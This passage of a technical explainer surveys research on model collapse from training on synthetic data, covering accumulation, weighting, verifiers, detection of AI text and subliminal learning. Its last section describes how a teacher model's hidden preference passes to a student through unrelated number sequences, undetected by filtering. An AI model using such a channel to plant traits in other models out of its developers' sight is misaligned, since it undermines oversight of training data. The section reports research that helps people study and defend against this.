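*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved this for linear regression. In its setup, each model relabels the same *n* inputs with its own predictions plus noise. With *d* coefficients and independent input features of equal variance, the first model's expected error is σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1). Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that replacement multiplies this error by *t*. Under accumulation, the multiplier is the sum above, so the error stays less than 65% above its first value.

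Part of the benefit comes simply from having more data. If the *t*-th model trains on *tn* examples, all from the latest model, the error is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*, which grows far more slowly than under ordinary replacement but still without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that purely synthetic datasets can avoid collapse if their size grows faster than linearly with *t*. With *t*²*n* examples, for instance, the error again stays below π²/6 times its first value, but the hundredth model needs 10,000 times as much data as the first.

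With a fixed budget, each model trains on only *n* examples drawn at random from all the data so far, so it doesn't benefit from the growing dataset. The table compares the workflows' errors in the example of the average, as multiples of σ²/*n*.

| Training data | 2nd model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic data only, in the same amount as under accumulation | 1.5 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
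| Fixed budget | 1.75 | 2.65 | 2.90 |
| Accumulate | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Original real data only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real data only, in the same amount as under accumulation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With a fixed budget, the error levels off at about 2.93, so keeping old data in the pool is enough to stop the error from growing, even if the training set never gets larger. The error is higher than under accumulation because drawing a small sample from the pool adds chance errors, some of which enter later batches.

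The last two rows show that a bounded error can still be large. The tenth model under accumulation has about 15 times the error of a model trained on equally many real measurements. Its error is also larger than the first model's, so the researcher would have done better to stop after the first model. The synthetic measurements add noise but no new information.

*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared replacement, accumulation and a fixed budget on three tasks: fitting bell curves in several dimensions, estimating a distribution by smoothing the data, and fine-tuning language models. Replacement led to collapse in all three. The test loss stayed stable under accumulation, while a fixed budget produced "slow and gradual" degradation.

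*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulated a similar choice with models that only count how often each token occurs. Each generation trained on just 10 samples, which makes collapse very likely. When the samples came from only the last few models, every run eventually produced just one token, though drawing on more models delayed this. When the samples came from the real data and all earlier generations, only one of 100 runs reached that state within 500 generations.

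### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the first models on TinyStories, a dataset of about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far, including the originals.

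Under replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose for every model size at both sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 1, and it rose faster at 0.3. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing sentences such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk." Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. The researchers also ran a purely synthetic chain whose datasets grew as fast as the accumulating ones. Its models still got worse, but more slowly than under replacement, as the regression theory predicts.

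The falling loss under accumulation doesn't mean synthetic stories are as good as real ones. Each model made one pass through its dataset, so later models, with larger datasets, trained for more steps and saw the original stories alongside many new ones. The same-size students of Kim and colleagues improved under similar conditions in a single round. A fairer baseline would be a model trained for the same number of steps on the original stories alone. The "real" stories were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they were probably easier for a small model to imitate than human writing.

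The loss of a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules stayed roughly constant over eight generations when new synthetic data was added to the existing data. When synthetic data replaced the existing data instead, the loss jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little.

The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and learn to generate new ones from the compressed form, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, the models eventually produced essentially one face. Under accumulation, the error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses and accessories. The researchers also mention earlier work by Martínez and colleagues, in which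 a different type of image model trained on a much smaller dataset deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

### Errors that always point the same way

One possible reason for the rise is that the π²/6 bound covers only random errors, which partly cancel. Suppose instead that every model shifts its output by the same amount *b* relative to its training data. Under accumulation, the *t*-th model's shift is *b*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*), which grows slowly but without limit. If half of every training set is real data, the shift never exceeds 2*b*.

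Narrow sampling has a similar effect on variety. The table shows the total shift, along with the variance that remains if every model generates samples with only 70% of the variance it learned.

| Workflow | Shift, 10th model | Shift, 100th model | Variance learned, 10th model | Variance learned, 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10*b* | 100*b* | 4% | Almost none |
| Accumulate | 2.9*b* | 5.2*b* | 55% | 28% |
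| Half real data in every generation | 2*b* | 2*b* | 77% | 77% |

Accumulating data slows both kinds of damage but doesn't stop them, because the share of real data keeps falling. Keeping that share constant does stop them. Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry, typical images, so this kind of error could explain why the faces they generated kept losing detail while the language models did not get worse. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the language models might also have declined over more generations.

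### How much synthetic data a fixed real dataset can tolerate

A developer can keep the real share constant without collecting anything new by combining the original real data with only the latest model's output. In the example of the average, this works with any amount of synthetic data. If the synthetic share is *p*, the long-run error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{p}{1+p}\right)$$

which never exceeds 1.5 times the error of the first estimate.

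More complicated models may tolerate less synthetic data. He et al. cite a 2024 result by Bertrand et al. that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) add in *When Models Don't Collapse* that most of the training data has to be real in every generation, and that later work allowed a larger synthetic share by assuming unlimited data. According to Xie and Hu, training is also more stable if the first model is close to the real data.

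In a simplified version of the argument, training multiplies any small deviation of the training data from the truth by a factor *L*. If a share *p* of the data is synthetic, each generation multiplies the previous model's deviation by *pL*, so deviations shrink toward zero only if *pL* is below 1. When the model only estimates an average, *L* is 1, and any synthetic share below 100% is safe. If *L* is 2, the share has to stay below 50%. A good first model helps because *L* may be small near the truth and larger farther away.

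Seddik and colleagues reach a much stricter conclusion, that there should be exponentially less synthetic data than real data. Their model predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed a given context. They derive an upper bound on how far a later model drifts from the first, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. With a million real examples and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the bound guarantees an expected drift below 0.1 only if there are at most eight synthetic examples.

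This limit comes from the method of proof, not from the model's behavior. Each later model is a weighted average of the first model and a fresh sample from the previous one, so the calculation for the average applies here too. The expected squared drift never exceeds half the first model's expected squared error. In the case with a million real examples, this keeps the expected drift below about 0.005, however many synthetic examples the developer adds. More synthetic data increases the drift, as the researchers' simulations confirm, but only up to this ceiling.

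Another experiment used a small transformer that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The first trained model served as the truth, so later models with the same architecture could in principle match it exactly, and most of the error would come from sampling. Chains trained only on synthetic text moved steadily away from the first model, while those that included real text remained stable.

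### The best weight when real data keeps arriving

In these workflows, synthetic data can at best do little harm to an estimator that already makes full use of the original real data. But when a developer collects new real data in each generation, the previous model's output can help, because it reflects earlier real data that may no longer be available.

Suppose that in each generation a researcher collects *n* new real measurements and generates *n* synthetic ones centered on the previous estimate. The researcher gives the real average a weight *w* and the synthetic average the remaining 1 − *w*. The real average has an error of σ²/*n*. The synthetic average has the error *V* of the previous estimate plus another σ²/*n* from sampling. In the long run the error stops changing from one generation to the next, so

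$$V = w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\left(V+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

Solving for *V* gives

$$V = \frac{2w^2-2w+1}{2w-w^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

| Weight on real data | Long-run error, as a multiple of σ²/*n* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.32 |
| 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.8 | 0.708 |
| 1 (fresh real data alone) | 1 |

Synthetic data helps if the weight on real data is between 1/3 and 1. Below 1/3, too much of each estimate's error passes into the next, and using the new real measurements alone would give better estimates.

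The error is lowest when *w*² + *w* = 1, which gives *w* = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This value arises because the quality of the synthetic data depends on the weight. In units of σ²/*n*, the real batch has an error of 1 and the synthetic batch has an error of 1 + *V*, where *V* is the error of the model that generated it. The best weight on the real batch is therefore (1 + *V*)/(2 + *V*), and the combined error has the same value. Once the error stops changing between generations, *V* equals this fraction, so *V*² + *V* = 1. At this weight, each real measurement counts about 1.6 times as much as a synthetic one.

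He et al. derived the golden-ratio weight for normal distributions, then extended it to a broad class of regression models and to estimating whole distributions without assuming their shape. The same expression for the long-run error holds in all these settings, at least approximately for large datasets. They checked the results on simulated data and one real tabular dataset.

They also show that simply pooling the data is never the best choice and can be arbitrarily inefficient when synthetic data dominates. The same calculation for the average, with larger synthetic batches, shows why:

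| Synthetic measurements per real one | Synthetic share | Error with simple pooling | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.526 | 0.282 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.503 | 0.096 |

With pooling, the error never falls below 0.5, because the growing amount of synthetic data leaves the new real measurements with almost no influence. With the best weight, adding synthetic data keeps reducing the error, because it reproduces the previous estimate with less noise. The best weight on the real data equals the error in the last column, so at a synthetic share of 99%, the 1% of measurements that are real should get almost 10% of the weight.

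However, the calculation assumes that the models have no systematic errors. If each model shifts its output by *b*, the long-run shift is *b*/*w*, so a weight of 0.096 would magnify the shift about tenfold. According to He and colleagues, Alemohammad and colleagues found that a modest amount of synthetic data improved models that also received fresh real data, but that too much made them worse. Magnified systematic errors may explain this result. Chance errors alone wouldn't produce it in the example of the average, where even simple pooling improves steadily as the synthetic share grows.

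If the developer is allowed to keep the old real data, doing so would be far better. After ten generations, the average of all the real measurements would have an error of 0.1, and the error would keep falling with further generations. The developer could even delete the measurements and keep only their average and count. The method of He and colleagues is meant for cases where neither the old data nor an adequate summary of it is available.

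### Models with more coefficients than examples

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* extends the golden-ratio result to linear regression with more coefficients than examples. As in the work of Zeinalpour and Najafi, training selects the smallest-norm coefficients that fit the data. In each generation, the same inputs receive fresh real labels and new labels from the previous model, and the next model trains on a weighted average of the two. If there are γ times as many coefficients as examples, and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the long-run error is

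$$\sigma^2\,\frac{2w^2-2w+1}{2w-w^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma-1} \;+\; \beta^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

where β² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. The weight affects only the first term, and in exactly the same way as for the average, so the best weight is again 0.618. For correlated features the other factors change, but the best weight does not.

The second term remains because there are too few inputs to determine all the coefficients, and new labels for the same inputs don't change that. If γ = 2 and σ² = β² = 1, the error is 1.5 with fresh labels alone and 1.118 with the best weight. The mixture therefore removes 38% of the error caused by noise but only 25% of the total error.

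In ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, the best weight for real labels depends on the penalty and the structure of the data, so it is not always the golden ratio. In the cases the paper analyzes, this weight is always at least one-half, which means real labels should count at least as much as synthetic ones.

### Models that learn from one another

The web contains text from many companies' models, and each company may train on all of it. A chain in which each model learns only from its predecessor describes this poorly. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) address the case where models learn from each other's output.

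The example of the average suggests that such mixing can help. Suppose two researchers each collect *n* new real measurements per generation and add *n* synthetic ones, half drawn from each researcher's previous estimate. With equal weights on real and synthetic data, the long-run error falls from 0.667 to 0.583, because each researcher benefits from real data that only the other has seen. As the number of researchers grows, the error approaches 0.5.

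The exchange also leaves the researchers with some of the same errors, so combining their estimates later is less useful than combining independent ones. It does not protect against a flaw that all the models share. If each model shifts its output by *b* in the same direction, the long-run shift is 2*b*, the same as for one researcher working alone.

### When accumulation is not enough

The π²/6 result covers linear regression. Earlier extensions to other models fixed the number of generations and then let the datasets become infinitely large. With ten generations, for example, the real share never falls below 10%, so these extensions don't show what happens as the share approaches zero.

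Barzilai and Shamir fill this gap for a much wider range of models. They study accumulation when each model is fit by maximum likelihood, meaning its parameters are those that give the training data the highest probability. They prove that, with high probability, the parameter error is at most proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples added per generation. This limit does not depend on the number of generations, though the required *n* grows as a power of the logarithm of that number.

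The proof requires several conditions:

- Every model in the family can produce the same set of outputs, so no model rules out something that another allows.
- The log-probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change, without sudden jumps or extreme slopes.
- Near the truth, any change in the parameters noticeably changes the model's output.

Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. For example, a language model gives every token some probability, and weight decay helps keep its behavior smooth. But the last condition is doubtful for large networks, where many changes to the parameters usually have little effect on the output. The theorem also assumes that samples are drawn from the model's unaltered learned distribution, so it doesn't cover sampling at low temperatures or methods that discard unlikely tokens.

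Without such conditions, accumulation can fail almost immediately. In one counterexample, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model is almost exactly right but puts a tiny probability, roughly 1/(4*n*), on values between 2 and 3. When it generates *n* samples, there is a fair chance that at least one falls in that range. The family of models includes distributions with an extremely narrow spike there. Placing the spike on the stray sample gives that sample such a high probability density that maximum likelihood selects this fit, even though it distorts the rest of the distribution. The second model is then far from the truth, although half of its training data is real. More data doesn't help, because for every *n* there is a family in which this happens with at least some fixed probability that doesn't depend on *n*.

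In another counterexample, a single family fails for every dataset size *n*, after a number of generations that can grow as slowly as log log *n*. For a billion examples, log log *n* is about 3, although the number of generations also depends on a constant.

Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that these families are artificial, and they think any counterexample would probably need such abrupt behavior. Still, the examples disprove the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse. They also identify a real danger in training methods that let one odd synthetic example change the whole model. A different method might avoid the problem. In *Model Non-Collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) look for the best guarantees that any method could achieve when estimating discrete distributions, such as word frequencies, in a recursive setting.

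### Can one real example be enough?

*Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), an article on a French science news site, claimed that one authentic human example among a vast amount of artificial data is enough to prevent collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) claimed that a single outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases".

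The research behind these reports is by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026 with Di Sarra as an additional author. It concerns exponential families, which are models of the form

$$f(s \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_a \theta_a\,\phi_a(s)\Big)$$

Here *s* is a possible observation, the φₐ are fixed functions of it, the θₐ are the parameters, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The general theory assumes the φₐ are bounded. A biased coin is a simple example of such a model. The main example is the Ising model from physics, in which tiny magnets each point up or down.

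In each generation, they fit the model by maximum likelihood to *M* samples from the previous model and *m* real examples. With no real examples, the model always collapses. In the Ising model without interactions, for instance, all the magnets end up pointing the same way. With real examples, the parameters can instead settle into a stable long-run distribution, proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

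where *D* measures how much the model differs from the real distribution *q*. If this expression has a finite total over all parameter values, the model doesn't collapse. For the Ising model without interactions, *m* = 1 is enough, even if *M* is enormous.

However, this means one real example in every generation, not one in total. Jangjoo and colleagues also write that the effect of outside data depends on the model's details and the data's source, which is a more cautious claim than "in all cases".

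A model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. In the calculation for fresh data, with simple pooling and a very large synthetic share, the long-run error approaches half the error from training on only that generation's new real examples. One real example per generation therefore leaves the model about as accurate as if it had trained on two real examples in total. If the first model was much better, accuracy falls to this level over roughly *M* generations.

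The paper's other worked example gives the same result. The Poisson distribution describes counts, such as the number of times a word appears on a page, and depends only on the average count. With *m* real examples per generation, the model's average varies around the true average λ with a variance of λ/(2*m*), the same as an estimate from 2*m* real examples. If a word appears once in ten pages, one real page per generation would prevent the model from losing it permanently, but in the long run the model would typically underestimate the word's frequency by a factor of about ten.

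A prior, which pulls the parameters toward values chosen in advance, can also prevent collapse. But without real examples in later training, the long-run distribution depends only on the prior and eventually retains nothing from the original real data. For the Poisson distribution, the prior tested did not prevent collapse.

King's College London also mentions evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and leaves tests on larger, more complex networks to future work. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes.

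## Selecting and checking synthetic data before training

Real data protects models from collapse because it contains information that the teacher lacks. A developer can also bring in outside information by checking the teacher's output and discarding part of it before training. The verifier can be a person, another model, or a program that runs generated code. It doesn't need to be able to write good answers, since recognizing them is often easier.

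### What a verifier adds

Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 questions and gets 60% of them right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 540 of the 600 right answers and 80 of the 400 wrong ones. The student then trains on 620 answers, about 87% of them right.

In general, if the teacher produces an output *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and the verifier accepts it with probability *a*(*x*), the student learns from the distribution

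$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_z q(z)\,a(z)}$$

Selection changes how common each of the teacher's outputs is in the training data, but it can't add new ones. If the teacher never answers a question correctly, the verifier has no correct answer to accept.

Selection also changes the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is still 60%. With the same verifier, hard questions fall from half the data to a third, and 66% of the accepted answers to them are right, compared with 98% for easy questions. The developer can restore the balance by generating more answers to the hard questions, but a larger share of the accepted answers to them will still be wrong.

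The student can exceed its teacher here without violating the data processing inequality because the verifier adds information. In the example, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right starts at 0.97 bits, and the verifier's decision reduces it by 0.39 bits on average. A verifier that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would not reduce it at all.

A verifier is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the teacher. Suppose half of the teacher's wrong answers come from one mistake that the verifier also makes, so it accepts 90% of those answers. It then lets through 220 wrong answers instead of 80, and only 71% of the accepted answers are right. The mistake appeared in 20% of the teacher's answers but appears in 24% of the student's training data. Because filtering still raised the accuracy of the data from 60% to 71%, the developer may not notice that this mistake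 has become more common.

### How good the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a condition for a task with two possible labels. The teacher mislabels a share *p* of the examples, and the verifier accepts a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited synthetic data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if

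$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

If *p* is above this threshold, accepted wrong labels outnumber accepted right ones, and the student learns the exact opposite of the right labels. The threshold is 0.82 for the verifier in the example, so the student could still learn the right labels from a teacher that is wrong 80% of the time. Without a verifier, the threshold is 0.5. The teacher in the example is wrong only 40% of the time, which is below both thresholds, so the verifier would make no difference with two labels and unlimited data.

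Verifiers matter more when data is limited. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that a perfect verifier made synthetic data as good as real data. One imperfect verifier worked best with about 10,000 selected examples and did worse with more.

The condition also counts errors across the whole dataset, but a real teacher's errors often cluster. If a teacher is right on most topics and always wrong on one, the overall error count is low, but the student will still learn the wrong answers on that topic.

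The researchers also trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers a program can check. After the model had trained on 200,000 examples, its first choice was within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close 60% of the time. But the model could not reliably identify the good candidates, and the one it assigned the highest probability was that close only 19% of the time.

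They then used this model as a teacher. A student trained on 10 million unchecked predictions, 50 times the number of examples the teacher had seen, was still worse than the teacher. Checking the predictions with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. They also tried verifiers that accepted every right prediction and some of the wrong ones. Students began to beat their teacher when the threshold in the formula reached about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting 54% of wrong predictions. The paper describes this value as close to the teacher's error rate, but the teacher was wrong about 80% of the time at this tolerance, so students beat the teacher with a weaker verifier than the theory requires. This may be because many "wrong" predictions were nearly right, as about two-thirds of all predictions were within 2%.

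In a third test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. The model then summarized all the articles, and the researchers selected some of its summaries to train students. They scored each student by how many words its summaries shared with the professional ones.

The best selection method kept the teacher's summaries that were closest to the professional ones. A student trained on the closest eighth did better than a model trained on all the professional summaries. This shows that the teacher had produced a lot of good material, but a developer who already had the professional summaries would have less need for synthetic ones.

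In the summarization experiments, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote better summaries than the teacher, but using it as the verifier worked about as well as selecting summaries at random. Keeping the summaries to which the teacher assigned the highest probability worked better, and produced a student that outperformed the teacher. Feng and colleagues explain that a verifier's usefulness depends on how its judgments relate to the teacher's mistakes as well as on its accuracy. They also think that the teacher assigned higher probability to summaries that were easy to learn from, and that the additional articles added new information. The eigenvalue model had no such advantage when it chose among several answers to the same problem.

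*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this kind of self-selection over many generations. In the paper's theory, errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but a model can prevent collapse by filtering its output according to its own confidence. A confidence score adds no new information about the world, so it can only help a model preserve what it has already learned.

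### Selecting what people prefer

There may be no right answer for a story or picture, so people select the ones they like. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that repeated training on output selected this way optimizes human preferences, provided the selection is reliable.

Selecting synthetic data by preference can reduce its variety. Suppose 10% of a model's stories are funny and the rest are serious. People compare two stories at a time and always choose a funny one over a serious one, and the next model trains on the chosen stories. A serious story is chosen only when both stories in a pair are serious, which happens 81% of the time, so 19% of the chosen stories are funny. That share rises to 34% after the second round and 97% after the fifth. Serious stories almost disappear, although people may have liked them too.

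A weaker preference has the same effect more slowly. If people choose the funny story only 60% of the time, the share of funny stories still rises from 10% to 43% in ten rounds. People are more satisfied on average, so a developer who measures only satisfaction would see steady improvement.

### When selection speeds up collapse

A filter that removes unusual examples can also reduce variety. Suppose a developer repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, discarding the most extreme 5% at each end before each fit. Each round keeps 62% of the variance, so 9% remains after five rounds, even with unlimited data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Qiao and colleagues that found that biased selection of examples can accelerate collapse.

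Zhang and Chen study variable selection. In genetics, for example, a dataset may measure thousands of genes in only a few dozen samples. Analysts often keep the genes that best predict an outcome and fit a model to those alone. Zhang and Chen examine what happens if each generation's model supplies the outcome labels for the next.

In their regression model, each generation trains on *r* examples with *p* variables, where *r* is less than *p*. The examples reveal only part of the pattern, and the next generation's labels contain only that part. If the variables are uncorrelated, each generation reduces the squared strength of the original signal to *r*/*p* of its previous value on average. With half as many examples as variables, about 0.1% is left after ten generations, and the choice of variables becomes almost random.

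A relevant variable is kept if its score exceeds those of competing irrelevant variables by a large enough margin. A larger sample makes the scores more precise, but this doesn't help if the variables are in the wrong order under the synthetic labels. Zhang and Chen therefore find that accumulating data works only if the relevant variables still rank high enough under the combined labels. Using real labels for a fixed fraction of the examples preserves part of the original signal, but it doesn't make the scores more precise because the sample doesn't grow.

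Researchers tested three selection methods on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. Over the generations, all three chose variables that differed more and more from those chosen with real labels. Even when the final model was fitted with real labels, its predictions got worse because it had no access to the discarded variables. A text filter trained on a model's own quality ratings could cause the same problem, since better training on the remaining text can't restore the kinds of documents the filter discarded.

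### Ignoring tokens that are easy to predict

Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, select individual tokens during training instead of whole documents beforehand. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reported in September 2026 that the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* had published a study of the method, truncated cross-entropy. It changes the usual loss for a token to

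$$\text{loss}(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \gamma\\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma\end{cases}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token and γ is a threshold, 0.9 in the main experiments. The model therefore learns nothing more from tokens that it already predicts with confidence. Like the token editing of Zhu and colleagues, the method targets text that is easy to predict.

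The researchers observed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to text it hasn't seen. Ignoring tokens with high probabilities should therefore reduce the influence of synthetic text without having to identify it. But they measured this difference for a model's own output, and most synthetic text on the web comes from other models.

The researchers tested the method on small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added a new batch of real text. The share of real text fell from 100% to about 17%. The table gives average benchmark scores for the Llama model, which has about 1 billion parameters. The mixed dataset combines Wikipedia articles with commonsense and mathematics problems.

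| Dataset and stage | Ordinary loss | Truncated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, real text only | 65.9% | 67.8% |
| Wikipedia, after five synthetic rounds | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Mixed, real text only | 58.8% | 60.6% |
| Mixed, after five synthetic rounds | 52.9% | 55.5% |

The new loss was better in every row, but most of its advantage was present before the models were trained on any synthetic text. On Wikipedia, both versions then lost between 6 and 7 points. The method may fine-tune these models slightly better in general, but these scores provide little evidence that it slows collapse.

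The paper's headline claim is that models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data, but this figure comes from a different test, in which models answered questions about the first batch of text after repeated rewriting. The figure is a ratio of how many stages passed before accuracy fell below 75%, so it doesn't mean that developers can use 2.3 times the synthetic share. The paper's conclusion puts the improvement at 1.7 times. The choice of threshold, γ, also matters. In a bell-curve simulation, γ = 0.85 greatly slowed the loss of variance, while γ = 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

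### Recognizing synthetic text

A developer who collects text from the web must identify which documents are synthetic to set the synthetic share of the training data. This is also necessary for adding a known amount of new real text, but not for keeping old data.

A lot of new web text already seems to come from models. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), Pew reported in August 2026 that it had found signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT came out. The share of tokens in a training run could be quite different from this share of pages, partly because developers filter web pages, repeat some sources and use older text.

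Any such estimate also depends on the errors of the method used to detect AI writing. If a detector catches a share *d* of synthetic pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of real ones, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{d-f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 35% of pages as synthetic. If it catches 90% of synthetic pages and wrongly flags 15% of real ones, the true share of synthetic pages is 27%. If it catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%, the true share is 49%.

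Even an imperfect detector can greatly reduce the synthetic share of a dataset. If a third of the dataset is synthetic, removing everything flagged by a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate leaves a synthetic share of 5%. But if all the synthetic text comes from newer models and the detector catches only half of it, the share is still 21%. The real text it wrongly removes may also be unusual, so filtering could discard useful material that is hard to replace.

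Watermarks are statistical patterns that a model adds to its text so that a detector can recognize it, but Shabgahi and colleagues note that developers have not adopted them widely. Myakala and colleagues developed a method that estimates how contaminated a whole dataset is with synthetic text, without identifying the models that wrote it. The method measures the variety of words, how quickly the frequencies of phrases fall off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then compares the results with those for text written before generative AI became common. Synthetic text tends to have fewer rare phrases and to produce less disagreement among the models.

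The method ranked datasets by contamination level, and did so nearly as well when the synthetic text came from model families the researchers had left out of its development. False alarms were harder to control. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, and a simple threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended. A better statistical procedure brought the rate close to the target.

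These tests used English text, small open-weight models, and a single generation of synthetic text. In a fine-tuning test, the contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the test couldn't show that removing synthetic text helped. Removing more text than was synthetic risked making the student worse.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who knows exactly which text is synthetic and checks every example can still miss traits that the text passes from teacher to student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the data seems unrelated to the traits, and called it subliminal learning. As Xie and Hu describe the experiment, the researchers gave a model a preference for owls by fine-tuning or prompting it, then had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model on this data,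 and the copy also came to prefer owls. Filtering the data for proper formatting didn't prevent this. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Cloud and colleagues explain this by shared initialization, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose fine-tuning changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount *δ*, and let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then change by about *Jδ*. If the student takes one small training step to match them under squared error, its parameters change by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

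$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's overall change, even if the inputs are unrelated to owls. A student with different initial parameters has a different *J*, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

Researchers disagree about whether a teacher and student must share an initialization for the teacher's bias to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the teacher converts its bias into patterns in the data almost at random, and only a very similar network can recover the bias from them. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without shared initialization. They fine-tuned teachers to favor an animal, trained students on the teachers' number sequences, and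 compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models.

The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
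| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initialization and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared initialization makes transfer much stronger, but transfer can occur without it. The strongest results across different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the students' language ability, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. However, Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered ordinary text, which is closer than lists of numbers to what developers use.

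In some models, much of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawing each number as often as it came first in the teacher's answers. This removed any connection between the numbers, yet 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A reader checking the sequences one at a time could not notice this pattern.

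The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In one of their tests, the LoRA setting with the strongest effect raised the rate at which a model mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The rate was far lower with much smaller or larger LoRA modules, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also largely disappeared when the background instructions in the test differed from those in training. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

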